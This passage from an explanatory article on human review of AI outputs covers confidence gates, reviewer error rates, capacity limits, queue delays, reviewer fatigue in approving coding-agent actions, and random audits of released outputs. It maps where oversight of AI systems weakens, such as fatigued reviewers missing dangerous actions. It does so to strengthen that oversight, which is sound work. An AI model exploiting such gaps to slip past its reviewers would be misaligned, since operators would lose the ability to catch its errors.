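Suppose a missed error costs *M* minutes and repairing a found one costs *R*. Another minute of checking finds the error with probability (*r*/*κ*)*e*^(−*V*/*κ*) and then saves *M* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

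$$V = \kappa \ln \frac{r(M-R)}{\kappa}$$

In the paper's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *M* is 600 and *R* is 10. A reviewer who knows that 17.5% of the outputs in gate A's queue are wrong would spend 15 minutes on each and catch 95% of the errors. A reviewer who assumes that 5% are wrong, the rate for all the system's outputs, would spend 9 minutes on each and catch 83%. Operators should therefore tell reviewers how often escalated outputs are wrong.

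Overconfidence in the AI system can look like efficiency if the operator records only the time spent on reviews. Lijo calculates that, in this example, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of review time per output but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the errors missed. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes.

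The model also predicts that a better AI system won't always lead to fewer errors after review. As long as checking is worthwhile, the reviewer leaves errors in about 0.85% of outputs, whatever the system's error rate. When the system improves, the reviewer spends less time on each output. These results depend on the assumed search times, and no one has tested them on people.

### Boundary regret

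The spoil rate applies when reviewers have the final say. An operator could instead treat the reviewer's opinion as evidence, combine it with the AI system's estimate, and choose the best action. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, calculate what the opinion is worth in that case. Their main point is that a reviewer's knowledge has value only if it could change the action.

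Let *b* be the probabilities that the system assigns to the possible states of the world, such as disease and no disease. Let *U*(*a*, *b*) be the expected reward of action *a* under those probabilities, and let *a*\* be the best action. After the reviewer gives an opinion, *h*, the probabilities become *b*ₕ. Boundary regret is what the operator would lose by sticking with *a*\*:

$$\text{BR}(h) = \max_a U(a, b_h) - U(a^*, b_h)$$

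It is zero if *a*\* is still the best action and positive if another action has become better. The value of consulting the reviewer is the average boundary regret over the opinions that the reviewer might give:

$$\text{value of consulting} = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\text{BR}(h)\bigr]$$

This holds because the updated probabilities average to the original ones. Sticking with *a*\* therefore has the same expected reward, on average, before and after the consultation, so any gain must come from switching to a better action. Shah and colleagues describe the identity as a form of a classical result about the value of information and checked the proof by computer.

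Suppose a system puts the probability of a disease at 30%. A radiologist's reading will raise it to 60% with probability 0.25 or lower it to 20% with probability 0.75. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as not treating a sick one, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 50%. Without the reading, the doctor doesn't treat and is right 70% of the time. With it, the doctor treats at 60%, doesn't treat at 20%, and is right 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 75% of the time, so the reading adds five percentage points of accuracy.

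Now suppose that missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The doctor treats at 30%, 60% and 20%. The radiologist knows just as much as before, but the reading can't change the decision, so it is worth nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a confidence gate. Consider a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error cost *L*. The reviewer's objection to an output is worth following only if the objection is more likely right than wrong. The expected boundary regret is then

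$$\max\bigl(0,\; rdL - (1-r)sL\bigr)$$

Reviewing is worthwhile when this exceeds *c*, which gives the same threshold as before. With reviewers like the participants in the heart-sound study, only 204 (44%) of the 468 objections in gate A's queue would be correct. The operator would do better to ignore the objections, so the reviews wouldn't be worth paying for. Giving those reviewers the final say would be worse still, because it would add errors as well as the cost of their time.

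### The chest X-ray test

Shah and colleagues tested how often informative readings change decisions. They used 500 chest X-rays, an existing AI classifier, and the readings of five radiologists for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. For each combination, they treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the correct answer.

For each image, they estimated how much the reading improved the system's prediction, measured by log-loss, and how much boundary regret it had. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two. They did this under three cost structures and repeated it on a larger set of 240 combinations, with six classifiers and eight radiologists:

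| Cost structure | Treatment threshold | Average correlation, 25 combinations | Average correlation, 240 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.477 | +0.470 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.051 | +0.196 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.112 | −0.056 |

When both errors counted equally, readings that improved the prediction also tended to improve the decision. The relationship was much weaker under the other two weightings, even though the radiologists and readings were the same. The −0.051 became positive in the larger set, and the −0.112 comes from only seven combinations because no reading changed any decision in the other 18, so the negative signs mean little.

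The result has a practical use when reviewers can see only some of the cases. Shah and colleagues ranked the cases by expected boundary regret, which they estimated before seeing the reading, and gave the radiologist those at the top. They compared this with ranking by distance from the treatment threshold, with ranking by how much the reading should improve the prediction, and with random choice. This table shows the average gain in reward per case when radiologists read 20% of the images:

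| Cost structure | Expected boundary regret | Distance from threshold | Expected improvement in prediction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Sending reviewers the cases they know most about worked worst of the three ways to rank cases, and under the first two cost structures it was only somewhat better than choosing at random. Ranking by distance from the threshold did much better, even though it uses no information about the reviewer. This is encouraging for confidence gates, which also rely only on the system's probabilities.

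When both errors were equally bad, boundary regret did clearly better than distance, winning in 22 of the 25 combinations. When missed disease was worse, the two tied in 18 combinations, but the advantage was larger in the set of 240, at 0.156 against 0.125. When false alarms were worse, review offered almost no gain under any ranking.

Weighting the two errors incorrectly did more harm than using the simpler ranking. Shah and colleagues chose cases as if both errors were equally bad, although missing disease was five times as bad as the other error. They selected none of the 20% of cases they would have selected with the correct weights, and the average reward fell from 0.961 to 0.894.

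These results come from past readings and assume that the system combines each reading with its own estimate in the best way. The gains also leave out the cost of the radiologists' time. To estimate boundary regret and the catch and spoil rates, an operator needs a record of how reviewers answered on cases where the truth is known, including cases where the system was right.

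## What if more outputs are flagged than people can review?

Gate A escalates 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 333 hours, which may be more time than the reviewers have. Overload can then reduce net benefit because reviewers never reach some outputs, reach others too late, or check each one less carefully. We first assume that reviewers correct every error they see and introduce no new ones.

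### A hard limit on reviews

Suppose the reviewers have time for only 1,000 outputs. Gate A gives all 2,000 outputs in its risky group the same score, so the reviewers can do no better than pick 1,000 at random. On average they catch 175 errors, and the saving falls from 25,000 euros to 12,500.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable when capacity is limited the realized net benefit. They give formulas for calculating it before anyone acts on a model's output. In their hypothetical example, a model selects patients for intensive care. With an absolute limit, such as three available beds, patients beyond the limit gain nothing from being flagged. With a relative limit, the hospital can exceed its capacity at some sacrifice, for instance by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers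 some of the lost benefit, but each false positive in a converted bed reduces net benefit by more.

Overtime and outside contractors do the same for a review team. If extra reviews cost 7 euros instead of 5, their threshold is 7%, and the weight of a needless review rises from 5/95 to 7/93. Paying for the other 1,000 reviews would catch another 175 errors and bring the total saving to 23,000 euros.

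A limit on daily reviews can reduce the benefit less than expected if the daily load is small. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model at Stanford Hospital that flags patients who may die within a year, so that doctors can talk with them about the care they want. They simulated 5,000 days with about nine admissions a day. The hospital would get just under half of the best-case benefit with time for one conversation a day, and nearly all of it with time for five, because few days have four or more suitable patients.

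However, the simulation applied its capacity limit only to conversations with suitable patients, so unnecessary conversations used no capacity. A review team also uses capacity when it checks outputs that turn out to be correct.

### Which outputs to review first

Ranking the outputs better recovers part of the loss. Suppose an improved score splits gate A's risky group into two halves of 1,000 outputs each, a high-risk half with 250 errors and a lower-risk half with 100. If the reviewers use their 1,000 reviews on the high-risk half, they save 20,000 euros instead of 12,500.

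Ranking by confidence works here because every error costs the same and every review takes the same time. Otherwise, the operator should rank outputs by expected saving, which is *rL* − *c* with perfect reviewers, and divide it by the review time if that varies. The table compares three invented outputs, with reviewers' time at 0.50 euros a minute:

| Output | Confidence | Error loss in euros | Review time in minutes | Expected saving in euros | Saving per minute |
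|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment field | 0.70 | 20 | 5 | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| Invoice total | 0.90 | 300 | 2 | 29 | 14.50 |
| Contract end date | 0.95 | 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 4.50 |

Ranking by confidence puts the comment field first, although it is the least useful to check. The contract date has the largest expected saving, but it takes ten minutes to check. In that time, a reviewer could check five invoice totals like this one and save 145 euros. In a long queue, reviewers should therefore start with the totals.

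If reviewers make mistakes, the catch and spoil rates enter the expected saving as before, and they may differ between reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) estimates how likely each reviewer is to get a case wrong, then assigns all the cases together to minimize the expected cost of errors within each reviewer's workload limit. In tests on fraud detection, this reduced misclassification costs by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The teams consisted of nine simulated analysts, so the tests support the assignment method but provide little evidence about real fraud teams.

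### How scarce time raises the threshold

When reviewers are fully booked, checking one output means not checking another. The effective cost of a review is therefore *c* plus the saving from the best review that the team has to skip. Call that forgone saving *λ*. An output is worth a place in the queue if

$$r > \frac{c + \lambda}{L}$$

| Reviews available | Forgone saving per review, *λ*, in euros | Threshold | Total saving in euros |
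|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 5% | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 20,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 25% | 10,000 |

With 1,000 reviews available, the next output in line is in the lower-risk half. Its expected loss is 10 euros, so checking it would save 5 euros after the reviewer's pay. With only 500 available, the next output is in the high-risk half. Checking it would save 20 euros after the reviewer's pay, so the operator should be willing to pay up to 25 euros for another review.

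The higher threshold determines which outputs enter the queue. The total saving is still calculated with the actual cost of 5 euros, because *λ* represents a missed opportunity, not money spent.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same effect from a queueing model in which time spent reviewing one output delays those behind it. The delay causes a loss of *θ* per unit of review time. Checking removes the remaining risk of error at a rate *g*, so it initially reduces expected loss at a rate of *grL*. A reviewer should start only if this exceeds *θ*, so the risk *r* must exceed *θ*/(*gL*).

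The cost *θ* depends on how busy the queue is. In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky outputs more common while leaving the arrival rate unchanged. Reviewers then had more to check, the cost of their time tripled, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. As a result, reviewers let more doubtful outputs through just as such outputs became more common. This is the right response to a fixed capacity, and the model doesn't include fatigue or carelessness. But a rise like this is a reason for an operator to add reviewers.

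### Two thresholds and diminishing returns

For yes-or-no decisions, a gate can work directly with the probability of "yes". Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set two thresholds on this probability. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a person. The operator sets a review budget, and the method finds the pair of thresholds that performs best within it.

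If the probabilities are calibrated and the aim is accuracy, the gain from reviewing a case with probability *p* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The gain is highest at 0.5, so the review budget should go to the cases nearest 0.5, as in an ordinary confidence gate. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the range of probabilities to review shifts. In the Columbia River example, it runs from a 1% to a 67% probability of danger.

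Muric and Minton ran simulations of 10,000 cases each, with most probabilities near 0 or 1. When people could review 20% of the cases, the best achievable F1 score was about 0.93, and reviewing more brought smaller and smaller gains. They also applied the method to a real system that decides whether two records describe the same thing. The system reached an estimated F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs.

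That last figure depends on the strong assumption that the system's probabilities are calibrated. The researchers used this assumption to estimate F1 because they had no correct answers for those pairs. They also assumed perfect reviewers throughout. Diminishing returns are expected, since a gate with any ranking ability sends the most doubtful cases first. The curve is useful because its shape shows how quickly the gains run out for a particular system.

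### Comparing agents by the review they need

Review capacity can also determine which AI system to use. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Scale AI for estimating how much human review an agent needs to meet a reliability target. READY uses one set of cases to search for the cheapest review policy that meets the target, then tests that policy unchanged on separate cases.

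The evaluation covered 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence, and the policy determines which verdicts go to a clinician.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Share needing review to reach 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
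| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

At these shares, 10,000 audits would require 3,920 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 2,960 with Sonnet 5. A hospital whose clinicians could manage only 3,500 reviews would have to choose Sonnet 5, which is slightly less accurate, so it could not choose an agent by accuracy alone.

The shares apply only to this target, this task and the review policies considered. READY also requires statistical evidence from the held-out cases that the target is met, so some of the review provides a safety margin. A target of 76% is also low for a clinical audit. An operator who can put a cost on errors should compare total costs, and use the share of outputs needing review to check whether the team can do the work.

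### Delay in the queue

If outputs arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog grows without limit. A team that receives 2,000 outputs a month and reviews 1,000 will have 3,000 waiting after three months. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies Little's law to institutions that review AI-generated submissions. Under this law, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the number of outputs reviewed each month, which here gives three months.

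Waits can be long even when the team keeps up on average, because outputs arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. For a single queue with random arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use a classical formula for the average wait:

$$W = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1+v}{2} \times m$$

Here *u* is the share of the time that reviewers are busy, *m* is the average review time, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If reviews take ten minutes on average and *v* is 1, the waits are:

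| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 16.5 hours |

The review team needs some spare capacity, so most operators would regret a cutoff that keeps reviewers busy 99% of the time, even though it looks efficient on a staffing report.

The effect of delay on the saving depends on what happens to an output while it waits. If the gate holds flagged outputs until someone reviews them, correct outputs are delayed as well as wrong ones. If each delay costs 3 euros, perhaps in late-payment fees, escalating an output costs 8 euros instead of 5. The threshold then rises to 8%, and gate A's saving falls to 19,000 euros.

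If instead the output takes effect at a deadline, a late review can't stop an error. If a quarter of the reviews in gate A's queue came too late, the saving would fall to 16,250 euros, assuming that reviewers still spend time on them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, also treats escalation as ineffective when the expected wait is longer than the time people have to undo the action. Its remedies include adding reviewers, changing the escalation rule, and blocking that type of action.

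Jung and colleagues simulated such a deadline, since patients may go home before the conversation takes place. The hospital kept 92% of the best-case benefit when arranging and completing the conversation took one day on average, and 62.5% when it took four. Having outpatient staff reach half of the missed patients after discharge added more benefit than one extra conversation a day on the ward, whatever the starting capacity. An operator could similarly have someone check overdue outputs after they take effect, if the errors are still reversible.

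Released errors can also return to the same team as repair work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks come back and need a long repair, so the average time per task is 51 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. Raising a gate's threshold to shorten the queue can therefore make waits longer if the reviewers also do the repairs.

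### When the catch rate falls with volume

So far, reviewers have been as careful with the last output as with the first. Suppose instead that they catch 90% of errors when they see only the high-risk half of gate A's queue, but 70% when they see both halves:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught | Saving in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk half (1,000) | 250 | 90% | 225 | 17,500 |
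| Both halves (2,000) | 350 | 70% | 245 | 14,500 |

Adding the lower-risk half catches 70 errors there, but reviewers then miss 50 in the high-risk half that they would otherwise have caught. The operator pays 5,000 euros for 20 more corrections worth 2,000 euros.

Testing each half separately would not reveal the problem, because the lower-risk half would save 4,000 euros on its own, with a 90% catch rate. Adding it loses money because 50 corrections are lost in the other reviews. Those lost corrections cost 5 euros for each of the 1,000 extra reviews. This doubles the effective cost of an extra review to 10 euros, which is more than the 7 euros in errors it catches.

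The result depends on how far the catch rate falls. If it fell only to 80%, reviewing both halves would save 18,000 euros and be the better choice. The two policies break even at a catch rate of about 79%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a person who approves the actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, varying how many of them the gate escalated:

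| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the escalation rate rises, safety improves at first because the reviewer sees more dangerous actions, then worsens because the reviewer stops catching them.

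Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real one can rest. The actions were mostly hard cases that Turan had labeled alone. The simulation shows that escalating everything can be less safe than escalating some things, but the 64% and 72% figures are of no use for setting a real gate.

Field data give this concern some support. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may reflect a growing backlog. Approval of human-written changes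 in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

But the researchers didn't measure the quality of the code. The agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. The results are consistent with a falling catch rate, but the study didn't measure that rate. It also tracked experience over months, not the number of reviews in a day.

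An operator can measure reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this and tracking approvals per hour and the age of the queue. It also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds that limit, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. To learn how volume affects the catch rate, the operator should vary the volume deliberately, because busy days may also bring harder cases.

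### Reviews per error caught

Managers who plan staffing may find net benefit hard to use, since few people have an intuitive sense of what a figure like 0.0263 means. Reviews per error caught is easier to explain. It is the number of outputs people check divided by the number of errors they correct. For gate A, it is 2,000/350, or 5.7, if reviewers catch every error, and 9.5 if they catch 60%.

The highest acceptable number of reviews per error caught is one divided by the threshold, so the limit is 20 in the running example. The same rule applies to biopsies per cancer found. If reviewers don't make any outputs worse, a gate that stays below this limit is better than reviewing nothing.

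A low figure doesn't make a gate good, though. A gate that escalated ten outputs, nine of them wrong, would need only 1.1 reviews per error caught but would release the other 491 errors. The average can also look acceptable long after further reviews have stopped paying. This table assumes perfect reviewers who work through gate A's outputs from the riskiest down:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors caught | Reviews per error caught | Reviews per error caught in the latest batch | Saving in euros |
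|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 4.0 | 4 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 350 | 5.7 | 10 | 25,000 |
| 3,000 | 369 | 8.1 | 53 | 21,875 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20.0 | 53 | 0 |

At 3,000 reviews, the average is 8.1 reviews per error, well within the limit of 20, but the last 1,000 reviews averaged 53 per error and lost money. The average therefore doesn't replace net benefit or Chow's check on the least suspicious outputs in the queue.

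When fatigue is a problem, they should instead count how many more errors the whole team catches when the queue grows. In the fatigue example, the second 1,000 reviews add only 20 corrections, or one for every 50 reviews, even though the average across both halves is one for every 8.2 reviews.

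## How can net benefit be measured when released outputs are never checked?

When a gate is in use, its operator learns about errors mainly from the outputs it escalates. The operator finds out about a wrong invoice total if a reviewer corrects it, but may never find out if the gate releases it. The calculations for gate A used the number of wrong outputs among those it released (150 of 8,000), which a real operator wouldn't know.

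### What the review queue leaves out

The operator can still compare a gate with reviewing nothing, because that comparison depends only on the escalated outputs. If reviewers recognize every error, the operator can calculate from the queue alone that gate A saves 25,000 euros. To compare the gate with reviewing everything, the operator also needs the number of errors among the released outputs. Without that number, the operator doesn't know what share of all errors the gate catches or whether it should escalate more outputs.

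Counting only known errors makes any gate look perfect. All 350 errors on record came from the queue, so gate A seems to catch 100% of errors, when it actually catches 70%.

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had angiography, the invasive test that shows whether they have coronary artery disease. Of those 471, 427 had a positive scan and 44 had a negative one. The scan was positive in 195 of the 200 patients with confirmed disease, a sensitivity of 97.5%. The other five were among the 44 patients with negative scans. Many more patients with negative scans probably had the disease but never had angiography, so 97.5% is too high.

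*Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves an identity that connects the errors a gate catches to the errors it releases:

$$\text{error rate among released outputs} = \text{overall error rate} \times \frac{1-\text{share of errors escalated}}{1-\text{share of outputs escalated}}$$

For gate A, this is 0.05 × 0.30/0.80, or 1.875%. A vendor who reports both a high share of errors caught and a low error rate among released outputs is therefore presenting the same evidence twice. The identity can't supply the missing number, so someone has to check some released outputs.

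### A random audit

Suppose the operator of gate A picks 400 of the 8,000 released outputs at random, and reviewers find that 8 are wrong. Each audited output represents 8,000/400 = 20 released ones, so the estimate is 8 × 20 = 160 errors among the released outputs. Escalated outputs have a weight of 1 because people check all of them.

| | Without weights | With weights | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
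| Total errors | 358 | 510 | 500 |
| Overall error rate | 14.9% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Share of errors escalated | 97.8% | 68.6% | 70% |

The unweighted figures are badly wrong because the 2,400 checked outputs come mostly from the risky group.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out this design for algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians read the charts of all the patients the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. If *m* of *N* unflagged records are in the sample and a share *r̂* of those turn out to be errors, the standard error of *r̂* is

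$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{m-1}}$$

The first factor shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole group. For gate A's audit, *r̂* is 2% and the standard error is 0.68 percentage points. Tang and colleagues calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, or about 80 to 310 errors.

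The whole interval is below the 5% threshold, so the decision to leave this group unreviewed stands. Reviewing all 8,000 outputs would cost 40,000 euros and avoid an estimated 16,000 euros of losses. Gate A therefore saves about 24,000 euros compared with reviewing everything, with an interval from roughly 9,000 to 32,000. The audit costs 2,000 euros and catches errors worth 800, so this information has a net cost of only 1,200 euros.

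The checked outputs must be a random sample. If reviewers chose 400 that looked suspicious, or 400 that were quick to check, the 20-to-1 weight would be unjustified. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates what checked outputs establish without any assumption about how people chose them. For gate A's released group, they establish only that at least 8 outputs are wrong and at least 392 are right, so the number of errors could be anywhere from 8 to 7,608.

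An operator can also group the released outputs by confidence and check a random sample from each group. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because they are used only to form the groups. Choi and colleagues simulated such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, where its true accuracy was known to be 80.54%. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when larger groups got proportionally more. Checking the same number from each group worked poorly because most answers fell into a few groups.

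Weighting can also lower an estimate. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a blind check of 90 labels from an audit of 1,400 computer-security tasks. The check oversampled the categories where the audit had reported a problem, and reviewers changed two of the 90 labels, or 2.2%. Both were among the 25 labels checked in a category of 149 tasks. The weighted estimate is therefore 149 × 2/25, or about 12 wrong labels, which is 0.85% of the 1,400.

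### When auditors miss errors

The interval for gate A accounts for random sampling variation but not for errors the auditors overlook. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, cites a vendor's comparison in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been mistaken, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any audit that relies on one person's reading.

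If gate A's auditors catch only 60% of errors, the estimated error rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, and the upper end of the interval rises from 3.9% to 6.5%. The decision doesn't change if the ordinary reviewers would also catch 60%, because that raises the threshold from 5% to 8.3%. As long as reviewers spoil no correct outputs and are as careful in the audit as in their usual work, the operator can compare the error rate they find directly with *c*/*L*. The audit will still understate how many errors take effect.

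Mixing the audited outputs into the ordinary queue without marking them helps because reviewers who know that an output passed the gate may expect it to be right and check it less, as Lijo's language-model reviewer did when its prompt understated the error rate. The operator needs a private record of which outputs came from the audit because those carry a different weight.

### When the audit finds no errors

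If all 400 audited outputs are right, the estimated error rate is zero, but the true rate could still be above zero. The chance that *m* random outputs are all right is (1 − *r*)^*m* when the error rate is *r*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With 400 clean audits, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.75%. With 40, the limit is about 7.5%, which is too high to rule out reviewing the group in the running example. Ruling that out would take about 60 clean audits.

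The number of outputs that must be audited rises quickly when errors are serious. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker should stop checking only if the error rate is below 0.85%, and showing this requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. The rule also applies separately to each group. In the CyberGym check, reviewers found no errors in 40 labels from the category where the audit had reported no problem. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* rightly doesn't treat its overall figure of 0.85% as an upper bound, because categories where reviewers found no errors may still contain some.

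### Choosing and testing a cutoff

The same checked outputs can show whether another cutoff would be better. Suppose a gate has finer-grained confidence scores than gate A, and its audit finds 8 errors. Five of them are among the 50 audited outputs with the lowest confidence. Those 50 represent 1,000 released outputs, of which an estimated 100 are wrong. That 10% error rate is above the threshold, so the gate should apparently escalate those outputs too.

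However, the operator found this group by looking for errors, so some of the concentration may be luck. Luck also inflates the result when an operator tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the highest measured net benefit. Suppose ten cutoffs would each save 20,000 euros, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3,000 euros. The best of the ten will appear to save about 24,600 euros on average. In practice, measurements of neighboring cutoffs share most of their data, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it always makes the gate look better than it is.

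The remedy is to choose the cutoff on one set of checked outputs and measure its net benefit on another. Outputs from the same document or customer should stay in the same set, because their errors tend to be related. If checked outputs are scarce, the operator can split them into five parts, choose a cutoff on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Four AI models did six kinds of document work typical of financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. Each model worked in three ways: plainly; with a source and a confidence for each answer; and with an additional pass to check its own work. Ahuja then calculated the share of answers that people would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1% of all answers. Ahuja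 chose the cutoff for checking in two ways, either knowing where the errors were or using half the cases to set it and applying it to the other half.

| How the model worked | Share to check, with hindsight | Share to check, on new cases | Setups that stayed within the 1% limit on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
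| With a self-check as well | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

Ahuja concludes that hindsight understates the review burden by a factor of about 2.7. That figure comes from the first row, where the models stated no confidence, so reviewers have no basis for skipping any answer and must check everything. For models that did state a confidence, in the second row, the factor is only about 1.2.

In the third row, the burden was even lower on new cases than with hindsight, but errors exceeded the limit in four of the 20 setups. So a cutoff can fail on new data by letting through too many errors as well as by requiring more reviews. Ahuja describes the self-check as the only approach that exceeded the limit, but the second approach also exceeded it in three setups, and a difference of one setup means little.

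The study also shows that separate test data can't correct a wrong answer key. One of Ahuja's keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automated checks passed. Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating an implausible result.

### Estimating the remaining errors from confidence

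If the scores are calibrated, the operator can estimate the number of errors in unreviewed outputs without an audit by adding up the outputs' error probabilities. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* to decide when clinicians could stop reviewing.

A language model read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It had to classify each change of drugs as a new line of therapy or a continuation of the previous one. Researchers need this information to choose comparable patients for a study, but the records often don't state why the treatment changed.

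The method, called evidence-calibrated selection, ignores the model's own confidence. It estimates the chance that a decision is wrong from clinicians' verdicts on similar ones:

$$\hat p = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

Here *n* is the number of similar decisions by the model that clinicians have reviewed, and *e* is the number they overturned. The starting estimate, *π*, depends on how consistently clinicians classify that kind of change. Suppose they have judged ten such changes and called eight of them a new line. After a small adjustment for limited data, the estimated chance of a new line is 9/12, so *π* is 0.25 if the model says "new line". If clinicians have reviewed six similar decisions by the model and overturned one, the estimated error probability is (1 + 4 × 0.25)/(6 + 4) = 0.2.

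A patient's confidence, *C*, is the product of the confidences of all the decisions in that patient's history. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence first, seven at a time, and the estimates are recalculated after each round. The estimated share of all *N* patients who still have an undetected error is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unreviewed}} (1 - C)$$

If 50 of 100 patients are unreviewed and each has a confidence of 0.9, the estimate is 50 × 0.1/100, or 5%.

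Clinicians had already classified all 136 patients for an earlier study, so Oni and colleagues could simulate the reviews and compare the estimate with the truth. This is how much of the cohort clinicians had to review before the actual remaining error fell to 5%:

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% |
| Lowest model confidence first | 62.2% |
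| Random | 81.9% |
| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 29.8% |

The model's own confidence was a poor guide because 96% of its scores were 8 or higher out of 10.

A real team couldn't see the actual error and would have to rely on the estimate, which was cautious. In the typical simulation, the actual error first fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 42% of patients, but the estimate didn't fall to 5% until they had reviewed 56%. By then, the actual error was 2.1%. A team that stopped when the estimate reached 5% would therefore do more reviews than the 44.6% suggests. Estimates based on the model's own confidence were far too high and didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients.

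This is a promising method, but the simulations drew repeatedly on the same 136 patients, so they provide little evidence about other hospitals or diseases. Unlike an audit, the estimate also depends on calibration. Gate A gives its 8,000 released outputs an error probability of 1%, so adding up its scores would predict 80 errors, about half the true 150. An operator who relies on such an estimate should test it with a random audit of the unreviewed cases.

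### Should uncertainty change the decision?

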